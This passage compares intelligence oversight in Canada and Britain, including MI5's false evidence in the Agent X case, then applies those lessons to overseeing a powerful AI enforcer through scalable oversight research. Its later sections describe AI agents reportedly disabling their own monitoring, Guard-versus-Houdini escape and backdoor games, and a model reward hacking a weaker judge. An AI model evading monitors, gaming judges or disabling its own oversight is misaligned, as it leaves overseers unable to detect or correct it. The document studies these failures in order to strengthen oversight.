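The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) needs a warrant from the Federal Court for intrusive surveillance. As in the FISA court, the judge hears only from the government, which owes the court a duty of candor. A separate body reviews the agency's conduct afterwards. This was the Security Intelligence Review Committee until 2019, when the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) replaced it.

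In 2006 CSIS set up a data analysis center that kept information about communications, such as who had contacted whom, collected under the court's warrants. Much of it concerned people who were not a threat to anyone. The judges learned of the practice only when the review committee described it in an annual report published in January 2016. That October, Justice Simon Noël ruled that CSIS had kept the data illegally and had breached its duty of candor. CSIS cut off its analysts' access to the data. In 2019 Parliament created rules that allow the agency to keep some datasets with outside approval.

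Justice Richard Mosley had made a similar discovery three years earlier. He read in the annual report of the commissioner who reviewed Canada's signals intelligence agency that there was a problem with evidence given to the court. He then found that CSIS had not told him it would ask foreign allies to intercept the communications of Canadians abroad. In both cases the judge could not have found the omission from the application alone, but a reviewer had read the agency's files and published enough for the judge to ask questions.

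In 2020 Justice Patrick Gleeson found a third breach. CSIS had not told the court that information supporting its warrant applications probably came from illegal acts, including payments to sources involved in terrorism. He described the agency's attitude to its duty of candor as cavalier at best and called for an outside review. NSIRA carried it out and reported in 2022 that the warrant process had become slow and burdensome, and that CSIS had trouble getting timely, useful advice from government lawyers. NSIRA later found that CSIS had broken the 2019 rules on datasets. Canadian reviewers have been good at finding violations, but CSIS has been slow to change.

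Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine national security work in any federal department and see almost all information, but not cabinet secrets. It can only make recommendations, but the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, can block certain activities that ministers have authorized. NSIRA's staff have been able to search the systems of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service directly, but for years the signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, insisted on finding the records for them. NSIRA objected that it could not tell whether it had received all the relevant records.

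### Two British inquiries into detainee mistreatment

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from the two houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. The prime minister can also remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports. The committee could only request information from the agencies until a 2013 law allowed it to require them to provide information, but a minister can still refuse.

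In July 2007 the committee reported that it had found no evidence that British agencies were complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of prisoners to places where they risked torture. It had relied mainly on evidence from ministers and agency heads. In 2011, after the fall of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, researchers and journalists found papers in Tripoli showing that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had helped deliver two of his opponents to him in 2004.

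The committee investigated again with its new powers and examined about 40,000 documents. In June 2018 it reported that British personnel had witnessed mistreatment in 13 cases. In 232 cases they had supplied questions or intelligence to foreign services they knew or suspected were mistreating detainees. In 28 cases they had suggested, planned or agreed to renditions.

Prime Minister Theresa May's government refused to let the committee question intelligence officers who had worked on the cases at the time, a restriction the committee considered serious enough to end the inquiry early. The committee could establish from documents what had happened, but it had much less evidence about who was responsible. Its 2018 findings were more damning than those of 2007 chiefly because it had read the agencies' records, but they came eight years after the end of the period it examined.

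### British judges and inspectors

Under a 2016 British law, a minister's warrant for intrusive surveillance generally takes effect only after a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, approves it. The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), whose inspectors also review what the agencies have done. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints and can cancel warrants, order agencies to destroy data and award compensation.

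The commissioners approved warrants in advance, but they did not always have complete information. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that from late 2014 until 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, had broken the rules on storing and deleting surveillance data. MI5 obtained warrants during that period without disclosing the problem, and reported it to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) only in early 2019.

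### MI5's false evidence

In 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from naming "X", an MI5 informant and violent right-wing extremist. To frighten his partner, "Beth", X had told her that he worked for MI5. A senior MI5 officer, Witness A, stated that MI5 had followed its usual policy and neither confirmed nor denied to the BBC that X was an informant. In fact, MI5's head of communications had told the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone that X was an informant in a series of calls in June 2020.

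The judgment in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) shows that several people came close to discovering this. Special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent a party excluded from secret hearings, asked MI5 for notes of the calls. MI5 replied that none existed and treated this as proof that nothing had happened, because officers would have recorded any departure from the policy. The head of communications later said he had "almost certainly" made notes, and MI5's rules required staff to write up media contacts. MI5's reply arrived five days before the main hearing, which left little time to pursue it.

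IPCO's inspectors learned more because they read the file. In August 2022 they found a record authorizing the disclosure, and their draft report of February 2023 concluded that MI5 had told the BBC about X. MI5 denied it. According to IPCO (2025), the commissioner, Brian Leveson, asked for documents to support the denial. MI5 had none from the time, but sent the evidence it had prepared for the High Court. IPCO then removed the finding, partly because De Simone had not said in court that MI5 had confirmed X's role. But he had said that MI5's account did not match his recollection.

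The tribunal made the same mistake in Beth's claim against MI5. Singh (2025) explains in *BETH v Security Service* that a lawyer assisting the tribunal had seen the correspondence between MI5 and IPCO but felt unable to challenge IPCO's revised conclusion. The tribunal also relied on the High Court's acceptance of Witness A's evidence when it ruled for MI5 in June 2024. Three oversight bodies had examined the question, but their agreement meant little because they all relied on the same false account.

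The truth emerged because De Simone had kept notes and recordings. In November 2024 he told MI5 that he planned to report the false evidence, and government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by its account. The lawyers listened to a recording in December, and MI5 admitted the error in January 2025.

IPCO points out that its inspectors found serious record-keeping failures, and that MI5 should have kept a clear record whether or not it had confirmed X's role. That is a fair defense of the inspection, but removing the other finding mattered to Beth and the courts. MI5 never told the High Court about the inspectors' view while they still held it. In Canada, by contrast, reviewers had published their concerns and judges had read them.

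### What followed the 2025 ruling

On 2 July 2025 the High Court ruled that MI5 had misled two courts, the special advocates and the commissioner. The court also rejected the conclusions of two inquiries that MI5 had set up, both of which had found no deliberate deception without asking De Simone for his account. The court was first given an account of the external inquiry that was presented as fair and accurate but left out IPCO's original finding.

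Later that month the tribunal set aside its ruling in favor of MI5. Singh wrote that in similar cases the tribunal should consider sending IPCO's inspectors to check an agency's evidence, if necessary without warning. Unannounced visits give staff less time to remove or destroy records.

The prime minister ordered a new investigation in September, according to IPCO's *Agent X Investigation*. IPCO's deputy commissioner, John Goldring, led it, although MI5 had also misled IPCO, which gave IPCO a stake in the outcome. In July 2026 he concluded that the officer who spoke to De Simone had known throughout what he had done, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). Others at MI5 also knew that the agency had departed from its usual policy, yet the false account persisted. Lawyers had not explained the duty of candor to the people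 who supplied the evidence.

By then MI5 had apologized to Beth and paid her compensation. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood promised tighter oversight (Lawless, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026). More than four years after the false statement, no court had punished anyone for it. On 3 November the High Court decided that contempt of court proceedings would not be in the public interest, though police can still pass evidence of other crimes to prosecutors (Reuters, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026).

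### Comparing the three countries

| | Netherlands | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | CTIVD staff can search the agencies' systems | NSIRA can see almost all records, but direct access varies by agency | IPCO inspectors read files; ministers can withhold material from the parliamentary committee |
| Power to forbid | TIB before an operation; CTIVD during some operations | Federal Court and Intelligence Commissioner | Judicial commissioners before surveillance; tribunal afterwards |
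| Technical staff | A technical expert on the TIB and specialists at the CTIVD | Specialists at NSIRA | Specialist inspectors and an expert panel at IPCO; few staff at the committee |
| Time to detection in one case | Missing safeguards: 7 months | Illegal data retention: about 10 years | False evidence: almost 3 years |

The detection times do not show which country's oversight works best. The Dutch committee was examining a new law, as everyone expected, while the Canadian judges had no reason to suspect that the data center existed. The table also includes only violations that someone eventually found, so a country with very poor oversight could appear to detect problems quickly. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of an oversight body's design from differences in the agencies' size, the law or how much each government publishes.

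Comparisons within a country are more informative. In the MI5 case, the inspectors and the High Court considered the same question about the same calls. The inspectors had the file and found the written authorization, while the judge received only MI5's account. Canadian reviewers likewise found practices that judges had missed. These cases are good evidence that independent access helps overseers find what an agency has left out, but IPCO's retreat shows that overseers must also be willing to believe the file over the agency's denial.

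Neither kind of comparison can show how often agencies mislead their overseers. To estimate that, inspectors would have to check a random sample of an agency's answers against its own systems and publish the share that were wrong. None of the three countries appears to publish such a figure.

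## Overseeing an enforcer more capable than its overseers

Some writers have considered whether very powerful surveillance and enforcement could protect the world from catastrophe. If an advanced AI did the enforcing, its overseers would have the same problem as those who oversee intelligence agencies, because the AI would know more about its own conduct than they do. The problem would probably be harder, because the AI might also reason better than they can.

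### The case for a powerful enforcer

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines that somebody discovers an easy way to destroy a city with materials anyone can get. He thinks deterrence would fail, because more than one person in a million might use the discovery regardless of the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people. To stop them, states would need what he calls preventive policing, the ability to catch almost anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction.

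Bostrom illustrates the idea with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what they are doing. Human officers review anything suspicious and can send police or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Both AI and people monitor the officers to prevent abuse, but Bostrom doesn't explain who would oversee those monitors.

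He acknowledges that a despotic government could use such a system to protect itself from rebellion, and that even an unused one would offer "turnkey totalitarianism" to whoever later gained control. As a partial safeguard, he suggests designing the system to require agreement from several independent parties before it operates and to show each official only the information they need. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

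Bostrom's argument supports only a narrow mandate to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but mandates tend to widen. The NSA used its foreign intelligence powers to watch antiwar protesters, and Congress added drug trafficking to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence 46 years after passing the law. An overseer that checked only legality could have objected to the surveillance of protesters but not to the amendment.

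### Is a more capable agent harder to control?

In 2019, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether a more capable agent is more dangerous to the person it serves. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responded to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's scenarios in which humans gradually lose out to the AI systems working for them. Hanson argued that these scenarios did not fit the large economic literature on principals and agents. Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* quotes Hanson's example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. Hanson thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average by choosing a smarter agent.

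In their reply, *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson accepted that controlling AI resembles an agency problem but found that the economic results do not transfer easily. The economic models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and their conclusions can change when the assumptions do. Economists measure agency problems partly by "agency rents", the extra benefit an agent obtains because the principal cannot fully control it. These rents capture only part of what people fear from AI, but Carlier and Davidson thought new models could still be useful because rents might be how AI agents accumulate wealth and influence.

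*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents already have the private information and differing goals that principal-agent theory assumes. It recommends drawing on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested agents produce the result a principal wants.

The intelligence record gives Hanson some support. The CIA and NSA abused their advantage in knowledge for decades, but they could still be corrected. Congress cut off money for Angola, and Justice Department officials forced changes to President Bush's surveillance program. The agencies knew more than their overseers but were not more powerful than the country's other institutions. Hanson's child monarch similarly benefits from judges, rival advisers and relatives who can remove a dishonest minister. But an enforcer that could stop almost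 anyone from committing a forbidden act might be stronger than all of these people and institutions.

An agent can also cause harm by obeying. The Pike Committee found that the CIA followed orders rather than acting on its own, and presidents ordered some of the programs that later caused scandals. In a note, Bostrom mentions the extreme case of an AI police force that could suppress all resistance, leaving a ruler with no fear of revolt. Overseers would therefore have to watch both the enforcer and the people who give it orders.

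### The four steps when the enforcer keeps the records

The table gives invented probabilities for the four steps from an abuse to its correction. Each is the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did, so multiplying them gives the probability that an abuse is corrected.

| Case | Recorded | Reported | Understood | Acted on | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good oversight | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 30% |
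| The enforcer controls records and reports | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| The same, but with perfect overseers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Independent records, but the enforcer still controls reports | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 11% |

In this example, most abuses go uncorrected even in the best case. When the enforcer controls the records and reports, the chance that an abuse is corrected falls to about 4 percent. Overseers who understood everything and always acted would raise it only to 9 percent, because they still would not hear of most abuses. Securing the records without improving the overseers would raise it slightly more.

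Overseers are more likely to catch at least one abuse if there are many. With a 30 percent chance of correcting each of ten abuses, they have a 97 percent chance of correcting at least one. With a 4 percent chance each time, they have about a one in three chance. These figures assume that the chances are independent. In practice, an abuse that escapes notice once will often escape again for the same reason, as the NSA's copying of telegrams did for thirty years. Investigators were able to expose that program afterward, but they might not get the chance if an enforcer used its power to remove them.

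### Applying the lessons of the cases

An enforcer should not control the only record of its conduct. The CIA could search a Senate committee's files because it ran the computers that held them, and the FBI's participants filter let agents single out Americans without leaving a log. A separate institution should run the recording equipment and keep its own copy of the records. That equipment should record everything the enforcer looks at or does, including acts its software doesn't count as searches. Overseers would also need to be able to search the records directly, as Dutch reviewers can.

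Someone who can see the same evidence as the enforcer needs to argue against its decisions. An outside lawyer can point out flaws in written procedures but is unlikely to discover facts the agency withholds, as the Carter Page and MI5 cases showed. An advocate against an AI enforcer would therefore need technical staff and access to the enforcer's raw records.

An expiry date can make an enforcer's supporters justify it again, as the 2015 deadline did for the bulk collection of phone records. But lawmakers who believe a lapse could let someone destroy a city will renew almost anything. They could refuse more easily if a weaker system, under separate control, could handle the most urgent threats during a lapse. A transition rule can also weaken a deadline, as Section 702's did by removing much of the pressure to compromise.

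Someone must be able to stop the enforcer, and a legal right to do so isn't enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says overseers need authority, relevant skills, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation. They also need a suitable intervention, and its drawbacks matter. Even the FISA court, which can refuse a certification, let most surveillance continue after serious violations. Overseers of an AI that prevents catastrophes would probably hesitate even more if they could only switch it off entirely. They should be able to suspend one function, or its operations in one place, and they should practice doing so.

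The officials who command the enforcer should not be able to dismiss its overseers. Fixed terms did not protect the members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, judges or a body inside the legislature might be safer. The law could also reduce the enforcer's powers when its oversight board lacks a quorum, so that a president who emptied the board would also weaken the enforcer.

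Having several overseers helps only if they get their information from different sources. If three bodies each have an independent 30 percent chance of correcting an abuse, the chance that at least one of them corrects it is about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). If all three rely on the same report, as three British bodies relied on MI5's false account, the chance may be no better than 30 percent. For an AI enforcer, independent sources could include separate sensors, complaints from the people it acts against, and reporters with legal protection.

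### How an AI differs from an agency

Some things would be easier to check in an AI enforcer than in a human agency. Overseers could give a copy of the AI the same case a thousand times, changing one fact at a time, such as the suspect's political party. Nobody can rerun the CIA's decisions of 2002 to see what its officers would have done with different instructions. Overseers could also ask copies of the AI questions they already knew the answers to and measure how often it misled them.

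Tests could also show how well the overseers perform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes other researchers' proposal for oversight red-teaming, which tests whether an organization's oversight would catch an AI instructed to subvert its work. If testers planted 50 violations and reviewers found 40, the detection rate would be 80 percent. If the same reviewers found 80 real violations, the true number might be about 100. That estimate would be too low if real violations were harder to find than planted ones. Tests on copies of the AI are also informative only if the AI behaves the same way in real use.

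An AI may have no equivalent of the CIA staff who went to their inspector general, the Justice Department lawyers who threatened to resign, or Edward Snowden. Copies of one AI would probably judge an order in much the same way, so they would not be independent witnesses. The engineers and officials around the system could still speak out, but fewer people would see abuses if the AI replaced investigators and police officers.

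The enforcer's reasons may also be difficult to understand. In *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks (2025) examines what happens when secret agencies use AI to help make national security decisions, or let it make them alone. In an interview with the same title, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) discuss the book's main metaphor, in which the outer box is the secrecy that already surrounds national security and the inner box is an AI system whose workings are hard to interpret. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, notes that agencies are racing to adopt AI, mostly in classified settings.

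Most reforms of intelligence oversight have tried to get past agencies' secrecy by giving overseers security clearances, documents and access to computers. This access worked well when the Church Committee read FBI memos, because the agents had explained their plans in plain English. An overseer with a complete record of an AI's calculations might still not know why it chose one suspect over another. The AI could write an explanation, but the overseer would need evidence that the explanation matched the process that produced the decision.

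The volume of work to review is another problem, even when people could understand each part of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls the difference between the oversight an activity needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 percent of the companies' new code. An enforcer monitoring billions of people would produce far more decisions than any committee could read.

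Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people at AI companies understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research or software and ask them to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the affected work would stop until they could. Repeated failures would suspend their unit's right to release anything. The researchers knew of no published system for checking leading AI developers that imposes such a condition.

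A government could adapt the idea by auditing random samples of an enforcer's decisions and questioning the officials who approved them. The audits would directly measure the third of the four steps. But they might slow the enforcer, and an official who understood a decision could still approve an abuse.

Using AI to do the reviewing would help with the volume, but overseers would then depend on the AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that nobody has verified that AI overseers pursue the goals people intend, and considers human involvement essential. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that oversight becomes circular if AI helps build the logs and monitors later used to check it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC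 News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Experiments with weaker overseers

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They used up to 14 language models in games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it.

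Engels and colleagues rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the Guard's expected chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 percent of the time. Each model also had a general rating, based on how people judged its answers in a public comparison. They then estimated how skill in each role rose with general ability.

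They used the results to study a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the steps' chances of success and looked for the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance. The table shows their estimates for a target whose general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

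| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The much better Debate figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. The estimates come from curves fitted to fairly simple games, and the models played the adversary only because they were instructed to. Steps in real oversight might also depend on one another. The figures are therefore weak evidence of the risk from an advanced AI, but they show how quickly a chain of imperfect checks can fail.

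Engels and colleagues also considered a society that has to succeed at oversight repeatedly. If each round has a chance *p* of failing permanently, the chance of keeping control after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 10 percent risk each time, it falls below half after seven rounds. An enforcer that is upgraded regularly would need new checks each time, so even a small risk per upgrade would add up.

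Their results suggest that some tasks favor the overseer more than others. In Debate, judges improved as their general ability rose, while the debaters' success stayed roughly constant. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models were more likely to produce a program that worked. A government designing an enforcer could look for checks that become easier as overseers grow more capable, but not much harder as the enforcer grows more capable.

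In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model answer programming or logic problems, a second model (the critic) agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, compared with letting the first model defend its answer alone. In those three, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers fell by about 7 to 10 percentage points.

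The critic helped in three of the five combinations, where it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of testing them. Britain's inspectors made a similar mistake when they accepted MI5's denial. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the problems all had answers that a computer could check. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a long exchange may not be necessary.

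Judges also have to stay reliable when a system learns to exploit their mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, approved its answers. The stronger model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, which is called reward hacking, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers added a critic that earned rewards for persuading the judge that answers were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

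The critic raised the trained model's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. But it worked only when the length of its criticism was limited. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues kept the limit at 150 words or less, although this sometimes prevented the critic from explaining itself fully. An advocate against an AI enforcer would likewise need rules that stop it from winning by persuasion alone.

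People may benefit from debate more reliably than weaker AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Many began with false beliefs about these subjects. After reading a debate between two AI advocates, one group's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. One model's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while a much smaller model's fell from 72 to 48 percent.

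More than 40 percent of the human judgments were still wrong after the debate. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent, the best result in the human experiments. Discussion after the debate barely improved accuracy. Panels of AI judges became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. In panels of copies of one model, judges who held a correct minority view changed their votes more often than judges who held a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, but increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

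These results support using overseers who differ from one another and record their votes before they confer. They also cast doubt on using many copies of one AI to supervise another. But the questions in these experiments had known answers, and the judges knew that the two advocates were arguing for opposite sides. A court reviewing an enforcer's claim that someone was preparing an attack might never learn whether it was true, because the intervention would have prevented the attack that could prove it. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using these scalable oversight methods in production.
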